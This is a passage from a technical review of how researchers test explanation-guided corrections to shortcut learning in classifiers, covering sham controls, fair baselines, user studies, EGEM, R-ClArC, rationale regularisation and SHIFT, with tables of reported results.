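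The main comparison doesn't include random regions, so it can't rule out that some of the remaining gain comes from the extra loss term. Making the targets more accurate, by requiring the right name as well as the right place, did raise VisFIS's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8% and HINT's from 63.4% to 64.2%. This is some evidence that the explanation's content matters, but the stricter rule also replaced graded importance scores with all-or-nothing ones.

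The improvement didn't carry over consistently to VQA-HAT, where people had marked the relevant regions by uncovering parts of a blurred picture. Reich and Schultz draw no firm conclusion from these results, because VQA-HAT's annotations cover fewer kinds of object and its questions often require common sense. But VQA-HAT is closer to the data on which HINT had shown large gains, so their reply doesn't overturn the original result.

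Sham controls would be more informative on a test that requires the picture. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz kept each question the same but changed the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, and changed the correct answer to match. Across five models, at most 6% of these questions were answered correctly without good grounding, compared with at least 36% on VQA-CPv2. A sham that only weakened the model's default answers should gain much less on such a test than on VQA-CPv2.

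### Building a sham that is a fair match

A good sham correction differs from the real one only in the content of the explanation. Its masks should cover the same area, its penalty strength should be tuned separately, and it should train for the same number of steps on the same examples. The right kind of random explanation depends on where the shortcut is.

Exchanging masks between pictures preserves the masks' sizes and shapes. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) applied this idea to a language model that learned to write a justification along with its answer. Shuffled justifications made the model less robust than the original ones on all but one of the tests, which is evidence against the idea that any extra text would have worked as a regulariser.

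A sham correction can use a mask borrowed from another picture, but if every copyright tag sits in the lower left corner, the borrowed mask covers the tag just as well as the picture's own. The sham would then succeed for the same reason as the real correction, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the explanation's content was irrelevant. To avoid this, the researcher has to move the mask to another part of the picture. In Decoy MNIST, where the square occupies a random corner, a borrowed mask would still cover it a quarter of the time.

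For corrections that act on activations, removing a random direction is usually too weak a control. In a layer with 512 dimensions, projecting out a random direction removes on average 0.2% of the variance in the activations. Projecting out a concept direction may remove far more, and could disturb the model more for that reason alone. A better control would be to remove the direction of a harmless feature along which the activations vary as much as they do along the concept direction. For counterfactual training, researchers could keep the generated images and shuffle the teacher's verdicts, but wrong labels can do harm, as random masks did in VisFIS.

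A sham correction, which uses bad explanations, can make a model worse, so the real correction should also be compared with the uncorrected model and with a useful method that needs no explanations. If the real correction beats only the sham, the test shows only that good explanations are better than bad ones.

Researchers can also vary the quality of the explanations, for instance by shifting a growing share of the masks. If the gain comes from the explanations' content, it should shrink as the masks get worse. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports that the quality of annotations matters more than their quantity, which would be hard to explain if the annotations helped only by adding a penalty.

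### Equal information and equal effort

Sham corrections don't test whether a simpler method could have used the same information better. Someone who masks the copyright tags in a set of pictures also records which pictures contain a tag, and that is enough to form the four groups and reweight them without any explanation of the model. Researchers can also use the masks to black out the tags or paste them onto other pictures. A fair comparison gives the baselines everything the correction receives, including any additional images, shortcut labels and shifted validation data. CFKD's comparison was unfair because its teacher had learned from balanced data that wasn't given to the baselines.

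Sometimes a baseline can't use the information directly. For example, a reweighting method can't use a pathologist's judgement of an altered image, but it could use the group labels that the pathologist would produce in the same time. In such cases, the nearest equivalent is to compare methods given equal annotation time.

The same applies to tuning. Ying and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for their baseline, and for the best penalty weight for HINT and SCR. For VisFIS, they tuned the weights of the objectives, the method of explanation, and the values that replace a hidden object. For one combination of two objectives, validation accuracy ranged from 46.1% to 70.7% depending only on the replacement values. They tuned on validation data, so the test scores aren't inflated, but they had more chances to find a good configuration for VisFIS than for the other methods.

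### Removing one component at a time

Many corrections combine several changes, and researchers use ablations, removing the changes one by one, to find out which are necessary. The objectives combined in VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.8 points on their own. These gains add up to 12.5 points, but the full method gained only seven, so the objectives' effects partly overlap. Testing an objective alone would overstate what it adds to the others. Removing it from the full method could understate its value if another objective compensates for its absence, so researchers need both tests.

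*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) combines an ablation with a sham. The method finds words on which a sentiment classifier wrongly relies, penalises that reliance, and adds a second loss based on altered sentences. On the hardest new domain, a collection of tweets, the gap in performance was 0.244 with or without the second loss, so that loss had no measurable effect. In the sham, which penalised reliance on randomly chosen words, the gap was 0.261. The paper presents this as proof that the attributions carry a meaningful signal, but the difference of 0.017 is about as large as the reported variation in each result (0.015 and 0.020). The sham was the right control, but the experiment needed more runs to show whether choosing words by attribution works better than choosing them at random.

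### A matched control for counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with patched automobiles shows how much of an apparent repair can come from further training. Their correction used counterexamples rather than explanations, but the same control design would suit both. They ran a matched control, which trained on the same images and labels without the patch, and another control with randomly chosen images.

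Adding 50 counterexamples reduced the flip rate by 23.4 percentage points, from 33.5% to about 10%. Adding 50 matched control images reduced it by 8.7 points and adding 50 random images reduced it by 9.2, though neither set contained patched counterexamples. The updates also replayed 5,000 ordinary training images in every epoch, so continued training alone probably reduced some of the model's reliance on the patch. More than a third of the fall seen with the counterexamples would therefore have happened without them, and only their 14.6-point advantage over the matched control can be credited to the patch.

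The attribution is more convincing with the larger update. With 10 images, the counterexamples lowered the flip rate by 13.7 points, but the matched control, which used the same images without the patch, lowered it by 8.8, so most of the drop had nothing to do with the patch. With 200 images, the counterexamples' effect grew to 27.7 points, while the control's fell slightly to 7.8.

Zhang and colleagues already knew which feature to put on the counterexamples. To test an explanation with the same design, researchers could use an attribution map to select the region they copy onto images of other classes. For the control, they could copy a region of equal size from elsewhere in the same automobile pictures. If the flip rate fell further than in the control, the additional fall would come from using the map to select the region.

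## Shortcuts that nobody had named, and side effects

Like Zhang and colleagues, most researchers who test corrections know the shortcut in advance. They tell the method which one to remove, or supply masks or labels that point to it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut and don't assess whether it now uses meaningful features.

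Engineers rarely know in advance which shortcut a real model has learned. The harder claim is that explanations could help someone find an unknown shortcut and end up with a better model. To test this, researchers need one model with a hidden shortcut, a similar model without one, and participants who don't know which is which. Some participants get explanations, while others get the same images, predictions and time but no explanations. Each participant names any shortcut they suspect and corrects the model, and the researchers then test the corrected models on shifted data. The model without a shortcut lets researchers distinguish participants who can detect shortcuts from those who distrust every model.

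### Four ways to test debugging

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, describe four set-ups from earlier studies:

- **Identify and trust.** Users see a flawed model's predictions and explanations, say what is wrong with its reasons, and decide whether they would trust it. A control group sees only the predictions.
- **Model comparison.** Users choose between two models with similar validation scores, only one of which is flawed.
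- **Identify and improve.** Users remove input features or mark errors in the explanations, and researchers measure how much the corrected model improves.
- **Data contamination.** Researchers corrupt some training examples, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels. They count how many of these the explanations help to uncover, and how much performance improves after relabelling.

"Identify and improve" comes closest to the full claim, because it ends with a corrected model. But its result depends on the flaw the researchers plant and the examples they show. An earlier study inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so a reader could spot the planted words without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review that contained the word "movie". The remaining sentences read naturally,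 but a model trained on them scored only 47.5% on test sentences with that word, about chance.

Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie". A user who inspects 20 random explanations therefore has less than a 50% chance of seeing at least one such sentence, and at most about a 14% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum for noticing a pattern. Studies that show users only the affected examples don't test whether users can find them. Clustering the explanations might shorten the search, but SpRAy's clusters were often unreliable even when Delzer and Bender knew what to look for.

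### Can people notice an unknown shortcut?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation on classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the class linked with the shortcut. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

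They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays, using ordinary input gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive values back through the network.

| Maps compared | Tag, gradients | Tag, guided | Blur, gradients | Blur, guided |
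|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the shortcut, and a map marking only the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of images without the shortcut | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of images with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first row shows that the maps marked a known tag fairly well but missed the blur. The comparison in the second row simulates a user who has no images with the shortcut. High similarity there means that the flawed model's maps look like a normal model's, so the user can't spot the flaw from them. This happened for the tag with guided backpropagation. The gradient maps differed much more, so the numbers alone don't support the paper's conclusion that these maps give no warning. However, the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs, and a real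 user has no normal model for comparison. Comparing the maps of two normal models trained with different random seeds would have shown how much variation to expect.

False alarms were also common. When the researchers added tags to dog photographs, the normal models' gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to a map that marked only the tag, compared with 0.71 for the spurious models. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

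Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal that the model was using a shortcut. A method that proposes concepts automatically by dividing images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

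In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method, and influence functions here list the training images that most affect a prediction.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
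|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject a spurious model, and that only TCAV did so after a warning. But SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made unwarned participants more cautious about the spurious model, though not enough to reject it. Participants who saw either one gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw no explanations gave both models a 4. Those who saw influence functions gave both models a 3, which looks like general distrust.

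About half of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, so experts might do better. Nobody in the study corrected a model, so the results can't show whether more caution would have led to a successful repair.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective. But even if an explanation contains enough information to separate flawed models from sound ones, a user still has to recognise the flaw.

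### When the explanations look right

Suppose a company buys the horse classifier and checks it on its own photographs, none of which has a copyright tag. The heatmaps highlight horses, the predictions are right, and the engineers approve the model. The model will still fail on a picture of a cat that has the tag. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses this case with explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), which weakens any part of the network that the approved images hardly activate.

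EGEM adjusts each weight $w_{ij}$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. In the simplest version, neuron $i$ contributes $a_i w_{ij} d_j$ to the explanation through neuron $j$, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_j$ summarises the rest of the path to the output. The new weight minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_i w_{ij} d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_{ij} d_j\big)^2\Big],$$

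averaged over the approved images. The first term keeps the explanations of these images as they were. The second penalises the network's sensitivity to neuron $i$ whether or not the neuron is active. If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, the solution is

$$w_{ij} = c_i\,w_{ij}^{\text{old}},\qquad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, EGEM keeps 91% of a neuron's outgoing weight if its mean squared activation is 1, and 1% if it is 0.001. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags would barely activate on the company's photographs, so EGEM would remove almost all of its outgoing weight. The final formula uses activations and no explanations, so the user's approval matters only because it determines which images count as safe.

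A single neuron may respond to both tags and horses, so a variant called PCA-EGEM applies the same rule to the principal components of the activations. These are the directions in which the activations vary most across the approved images.

Linhardt and colleagues used three sets of images for each task. The original model's training data contained a shortcut in one class. The correction data had 700 correctly classified images per class, all without the shortcut. For the test, the researchers compared clean images with copies that all carried the shortcut, whatever their class. The tasks included digits with a three-pixel mark on many of the 8s, skin lesions with coloured patches, and ImageNet photographs with watermarks or grey frames.

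On the digits, the original model lost about 30% of its clean accuracy to the artefact, while every corrected model stayed within 4%. On the skin lesions, PCA-EGEM was the only method that improved accuracy on patched images by more than 10 points. Fine-tuning on the clean lesions left that accuracy almost unchanged, so further training on images without the shortcut was not enough to stop the network from relying on it. PCA-EGEM also worked well on most of the watermark tasks. No method improved accuracy on the framed pictures, where the frame had done little to reduce it.

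Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean validation images by no more than 5%. An engineer can apply this rule without knowing the shortcut, but the researchers based their recommended limit of 1% to 5% on these experiments, in which they could see the accuracy on altered images.

The main danger is that EGEM can't distinguish an unused shortcut from a useful feature missing from the approved images, such as the signs of a rare disease. Clean accuracy tended to fall when the researchers used fewer images for the correction. The experiments are good evidence that a correction can weaken a shortcut nobody has named, but they don't test whether users can tell which images are safe, because the researchers removed the contaminated images themselves and no user judged any explanations.

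### An automated critic

A vision-language model, which can describe and reason about pictures in words, could take over the search. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues use one to draw the masks for Ross's gradient penalty:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn.
2. Compute attribution maps and divide the positive attribution into a few regions.
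3. Give GPT-4o the image, the regions, the true label and an expert's short description of the class, and ask which regions are relevant.
4. Have a second model turn each answer into a yes or no, guided by examples of human verdicts.
5. Fine-tune the classifier with a penalty on the irrelevant regions.

The first step partly solves the search problem that Idahl and colleagues raised. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the selected images had a hospital tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.

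On these X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points while maintaining overall accuracy. Subsampling, which trains on groups of equal size, raised it further but lowered overall accuracy and needed a shortcut label for every image. The method also improved worst-group accuracy on skin lesions with coloured bandages, and nearly matched the results of exact masks on Decoy MNIST.

The shortcuts were only partly unknown to the critic. The experts' descriptions explained how to recognise each class, so the critic had to work out for itself that a letter beside a knee was irrelevant. But the researchers knew all three shortcuts, and each was a visible object in its own region. A critic that judges regions would be unlikely to find a blur or a colour cast. Decoy MNIST and the bandages had also appeared in earlier papers, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

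In the skin lesion images, GPT-4o rejected every region outside the lesion, including regions without a bandage. This could remove background shortcuts that nobody had named, but the researchers measured only the effect of bandages. The critic's reported accuracy, 87% on the knee images, is the share of rejected regions that contained part of a tag, so it doesn't count tags the critic missed.

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were right only 42% of the time, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training or from penalising attribution in general. A sham correction that rejected random regions would help settle this.

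In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tests a critic that gets no list of candidate shortcuts. The critic compares images that a classifier gets wrong, or only barely right, with those it classifies most confidently. Other AI models describe the differences, turn them into hypotheses such as "the background matters", and edit images to test each one. The critic correctly identified the background as a shortcut in the Waterbirds pictures, gender in the CelebA portraits, and both shortcuts planted in the UrbanCars benchmark.

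At first the critic raised many false alarms, accepting 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. It accepted none after Alavi made such placebos the standard of comparison, although Alavi chose this standard after seeing the results.

Finding a shortcut did not guarantee a good repair. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "Exact edits" means the critic could choose from a library of the benchmark's own operations, which already reveals what kinds of shortcut to expect.

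| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available |
| Edits by a generative model | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

The generated edits are the fairer test of the full claim. They helped on two of these three datasets, even though, where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. These shortcuts are also well known, so performance on an obscure one remains untested.

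### When removing one shortcut exposes another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset. The model has to name a car's body type, and it can use both the background and an object beside the car as shortcuts. The training set has 8,000 images, with separate labels for body type, background and object. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. They propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, that reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once without this effect.

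Alavi reproduced the problem using Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The method removed the accuracy loss caused by a misleading background, but the loss caused by a misleading object grew to 16.4 points. Just Train Twice doesn't use explanations, so the result shows a risk for corrections in general, but not how often explanation-based corrections have this problem.

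Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the real feature and $s_j$ the strength of each shortcut $j$ that the model still uses. The model is right when

$$M=s_c+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{contradicts}}s_j>0,$$

where "agrees" means that the shortcut points to the true class. Suppose the body type has strength 1, the background 4 and the object 2.

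| Background | Object | $M$ before correction | $M$ after removing the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 7 | 3 |
| Agrees | Contradicts | 3 | −1 |
| Contradicts | Agrees | −1 | 3 |
| Contradicts | Contradicts | −5 | −1 |

The correction repairs one group but breaks another because the background had been compensating for misleading objects. The object's strength hasn't changed, so a new error in one group doesn't prove that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. The lowest $M$ still rises from −5 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

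The same pattern appeared in deep networks. Alavi pasted birds onto photographs of land or water, which made the background one shortcut, and added a watermark as a second. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

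In a harder task with eight shortcuts, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the other four were misleading. Testing a correction only on the shortcuts it targets would miss this drop.

A flip test can also miss shortcuts when a model has several. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the others outweighed it, and the flip test found none in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the model's output score instead revealed all eight. *MiMu* (2025), which studies multiple shortcuts in transformers, speculates that a weak shortcut can also reduce a model's reliance on a strong one.

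### Corrections that damage useful features

A correction can also harm the model when no other shortcut is involved. P-ClArC removes a concept direction from the activations of every image, assuming that clean images don't vary along it. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues found in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that they do. In a skin-lesion classifier, the direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Similarly, removing a hurdle's stripes from a horse classifier could make zebras harder to recognise.

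Their remedy, R-ClArC, applies the projection only when a condition is met. The condition can be that the model predicts a class linked to the artefact, that a separate detector finds the artefact, or both. Bareeva and colleagues tested it on ISIC2019, correcting for bandages, skin markers and reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

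| When the correction applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Linked class predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artefact detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Correcting every image lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. The class condition avoided most of this damage and improved accuracy on images with reflections in all three networks. The detector helped less. With VGG-16, it recovered only 7.5 points on these images, compared with 36.7 when every image was corrected, probably because it missed many reflections. With ResNet-18, accuracy was lower than without any correction, so the paper's statement that R-ClArC consistently beats the original models is too broad.

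High clean accuracy can also mean that the correction did very little. The researchers had trained networks on a synthetic bird dataset to predict the wrong class whenever a green box appeared. On a ResNet-18, R-ClArC with the detector raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. With both conditions, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 kept their clean accuracy, but their accuracy on pictures with the box did not change from 27.3% and 6.1%. Applying the projection to every image hadn't helped these two networks either.

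## Corrections to language models

Researchers correcting text classifiers can often use an existing dataset as a shifted test set, while those correcting image classifiers usually have to build one. For example, a classifier trained on short film reviews should also work on restaurant reviews, which other people have already collected and labelled. But the two collections differ in topic, length and vocabulary at once, so a gain on the restaurant reviews doesn't show which shortcut the correction weakened.

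Researchers have mainly used such tests on corrections that train a text classifier to rely on words people marked as relevant. A newer kind of correction removes internal features of a language model after an interpretability method has made them readable. Its best-known test is closer to the image experiments, because the researchers selected training data in which a known shortcut predicted the label.

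### Training on marked words

For a text, the rationale mask has a 1 for each word that supports the label and a 0 for every other word. The correction adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Phi(\hat r,r),$$

where $r$ is the mask, $\hat r$ is the model's attribution to each word, and $\Phi$ measures how much they differ. Ross's penalty only discourages attribution outside the mask, but most versions of this one also reward attribution inside it.

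Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared 18 versions, combining six choices of $\Phi$ with three sources of attribution: the gradient multiplied by the input, the attention weights in the last layer, and a separately trained extractor. For sentiment analysis, they trained on short film reviews (SST) and tested on product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp and long film reviews (Movies). For language inference, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs.

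The table gives the mean of three runs, with standard deviations for the new datasets. The sentiment scores are accuracy in percent. The inference scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally.

| Training | SST (matched) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (matched) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
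| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient, ranking only | 94.4 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 69.1 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

The versions have nearly the same accuracy on SST but differ by more than 20 points on the long film reviews. The ranking version, which only requires that marked words get more attribution than unmarked ones, had the best score on MNLI but was worse than no correction on all three sets of reviews. An engineer therefore can't assume that a version that works on one task will work on another. Joshi and colleagues tuned their settings on matched data and used the gradient version with absolute error in later experiments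 because it did best on that data, so their choice didn't depend on the new datasets.

They report that this version improved significantly on the uncorrected model, but the published means and standard deviations don't support that. With three runs each, Welch's test gives one-sided p-values above 0.1 on all three sets of reviews and about 0.08 on MNLI. The uncorrected model varied so much between runs that even a gain of nearly six points on Movies could be due to chance.

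Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which small edits change the meaning of a test example. They measured consistency, the share of examples that the model gets right in the original and every edited version. The gradient version raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5% for IMDb film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% for language inference.

### Did the marks matter?

None of these comparisons includes a sham correction, but some of Joshi and colleagues' other experiments give hints.

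In one of them, they replaced the marks made for each review with general lists of sentiment words, and counted every listed word as relevant in every review. The gradient version then scored 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movies, almost the same as before. Marking each review individually therefore had no measurable benefit on these datasets. The lists may have taught the model which words carry sentiment, or the penalty may have helped regardless of which words were listed. Repeating the test with random words of similar frequency would distinguish between these explanations.

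Another experiment varied the share of training reviews that had rationales. If the content of the rationales produced the gain, accuracy should rise with that share. When the reviews given rationales were chosen at random, accuracy on Movies was 89.8% without rationales, 92.4% when 5% of the reviews had them, 86.2% at 15%, 89.8% at 50% and 95.5% at 100%. The irregular pattern suggests that differences between runs were as large as the effect of the rationales.

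Joshi and colleagues also timed annotators, who took about 110 seconds to highlight the relevant words in a review with a known label and 141 seconds to label a new one. They conclude that half an hour of highlighting (16 reviews) improves performance on the review datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 new reviews). Neither kind of annotation helped on the contrast sets, where consistency was 71.8% with no further annotation, 72.2% after half an hour of highlighting and 71.6% after a day of labelling.

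### More runs and other explanation methods

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the corrected models relied more on the marked words. They used the same sentiment task and model architecture, with 15 runs per version. Their tests included explanation methods that had not been used in training.

They guided some models with last-layer attention and others with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. In both cases they tried the usual penalty and a stricter constraint:

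$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b.$$

Here $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the mismatch between the attribution and the mask, and $b$ is close to the lowest $L_{\text{expl}}$ a model can reach when trained on the mismatch alone. With the penalty, training can sacrifice some agreement with the mask to improve classification, but the constraint largely prevents this.

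The table gives macro F1 on the new datasets and plausibility on held-out SST reviews. Plausibility is the percentage chance that a marked word gets more attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions score 50. DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network and was not used to train any of the models.

| Training | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp | F1, IMDb | Plausibility, attention | Plausibility, rollout | Plausibility, DecompX |
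|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 |
| Attention, penalty | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, penalty | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Attention, constraint | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, constraint | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 |

The penalty on attention raised F1 by 0.7 to 2.1 points on these datasets, much less than the gains in the earlier study. Much of the average gain came from fewer bad runs. The attention weights moved sharply onto the marked words, but DecompX detected almost no change in which words the network used. The network had instead learned to produce good attention weights in its last layer. Image classifiers showed the same pattern when researchers trained them on one kind of heatmap and checked them with another.

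The explanation methods gave consistent evidence that the model relied more on the marked words only when the constraint applied to a method that covers the whole network, such as rollout. With rollout, F1 fell by 1.5 to 2 points on all three datasets. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on marked words doesn't seem to cause the gains on new data.

This is convincing evidence against the penalty on attention, but weaker evidence against using marked words in general, because the constraint was so strict. The constraint pushed the model to spread its attribution evenly over the marked words and give the rest almost none, although some marked words matter more than others. A milder shift towards the marked words might still help. The masks are also imperfect, because a heuristic derived them from people's sentiment labels for individual phrases.

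F1 on new data varied widely across the 15 runs, and neither matched F1 nor the plausibility of a model's explanations predicted which runs would do well. An engineer who trains several corrected models would have no good way to pick one without labelled examples from the new source.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested a penalty on last-layer attention more broadly. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six text datasets, with three runs each. The penalty raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 model-dataset combinations, about what you would expect if it had no effect. The gain was consistent across resampled runs in only ten combinations, five of which involved BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once.

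Most of these tests used matched data, where a good correction need not raise the score, but one tested whether models could recognise sentences that contain an argument on topics absent from training. Correction raised BERT's F1 by 14% relative to the uncorrected model on these unfamiliar topics, but by only 1% on familiar ones. The two models that read from left to right, as most chatbots do, gained nothing in either case. Kamp and colleagues kept the default settings almost unchanged, so tuning might have produced more gains.

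The method remains in use. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adds a squared-error penalty on attention for posts labelled offensive or hateful, and presents the resulting explanations as plausible and faithful. Ferreira and colleagues' results are a reason to check this claim with explanation methods that cover the whole network.

### SHIFT and the biographies

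Marked words show a model which parts of the input to use. The SHIFT procedure, introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), instead involves finding what a model is using internally and deleting the parts unrelated to the task.

It depends on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

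$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active (usually zero), $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not capture. These features tend to be easier for people to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things.

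Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies in which the task is to name the person's profession. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, and no training example showed which one was intended. Two of the four groups were empty, which rules out reweighting. The correction went as follows:

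1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training biographies. The exact effect of feature $i$ is $m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)$, where $m$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated it with gradients. They kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. Interpret each of these by reading the passages from a general text collection that activate it most, and by checking which words become more or less likely when it is removed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
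3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the corrected classifier further on the same biased biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in that column. All figures are percentages.

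| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
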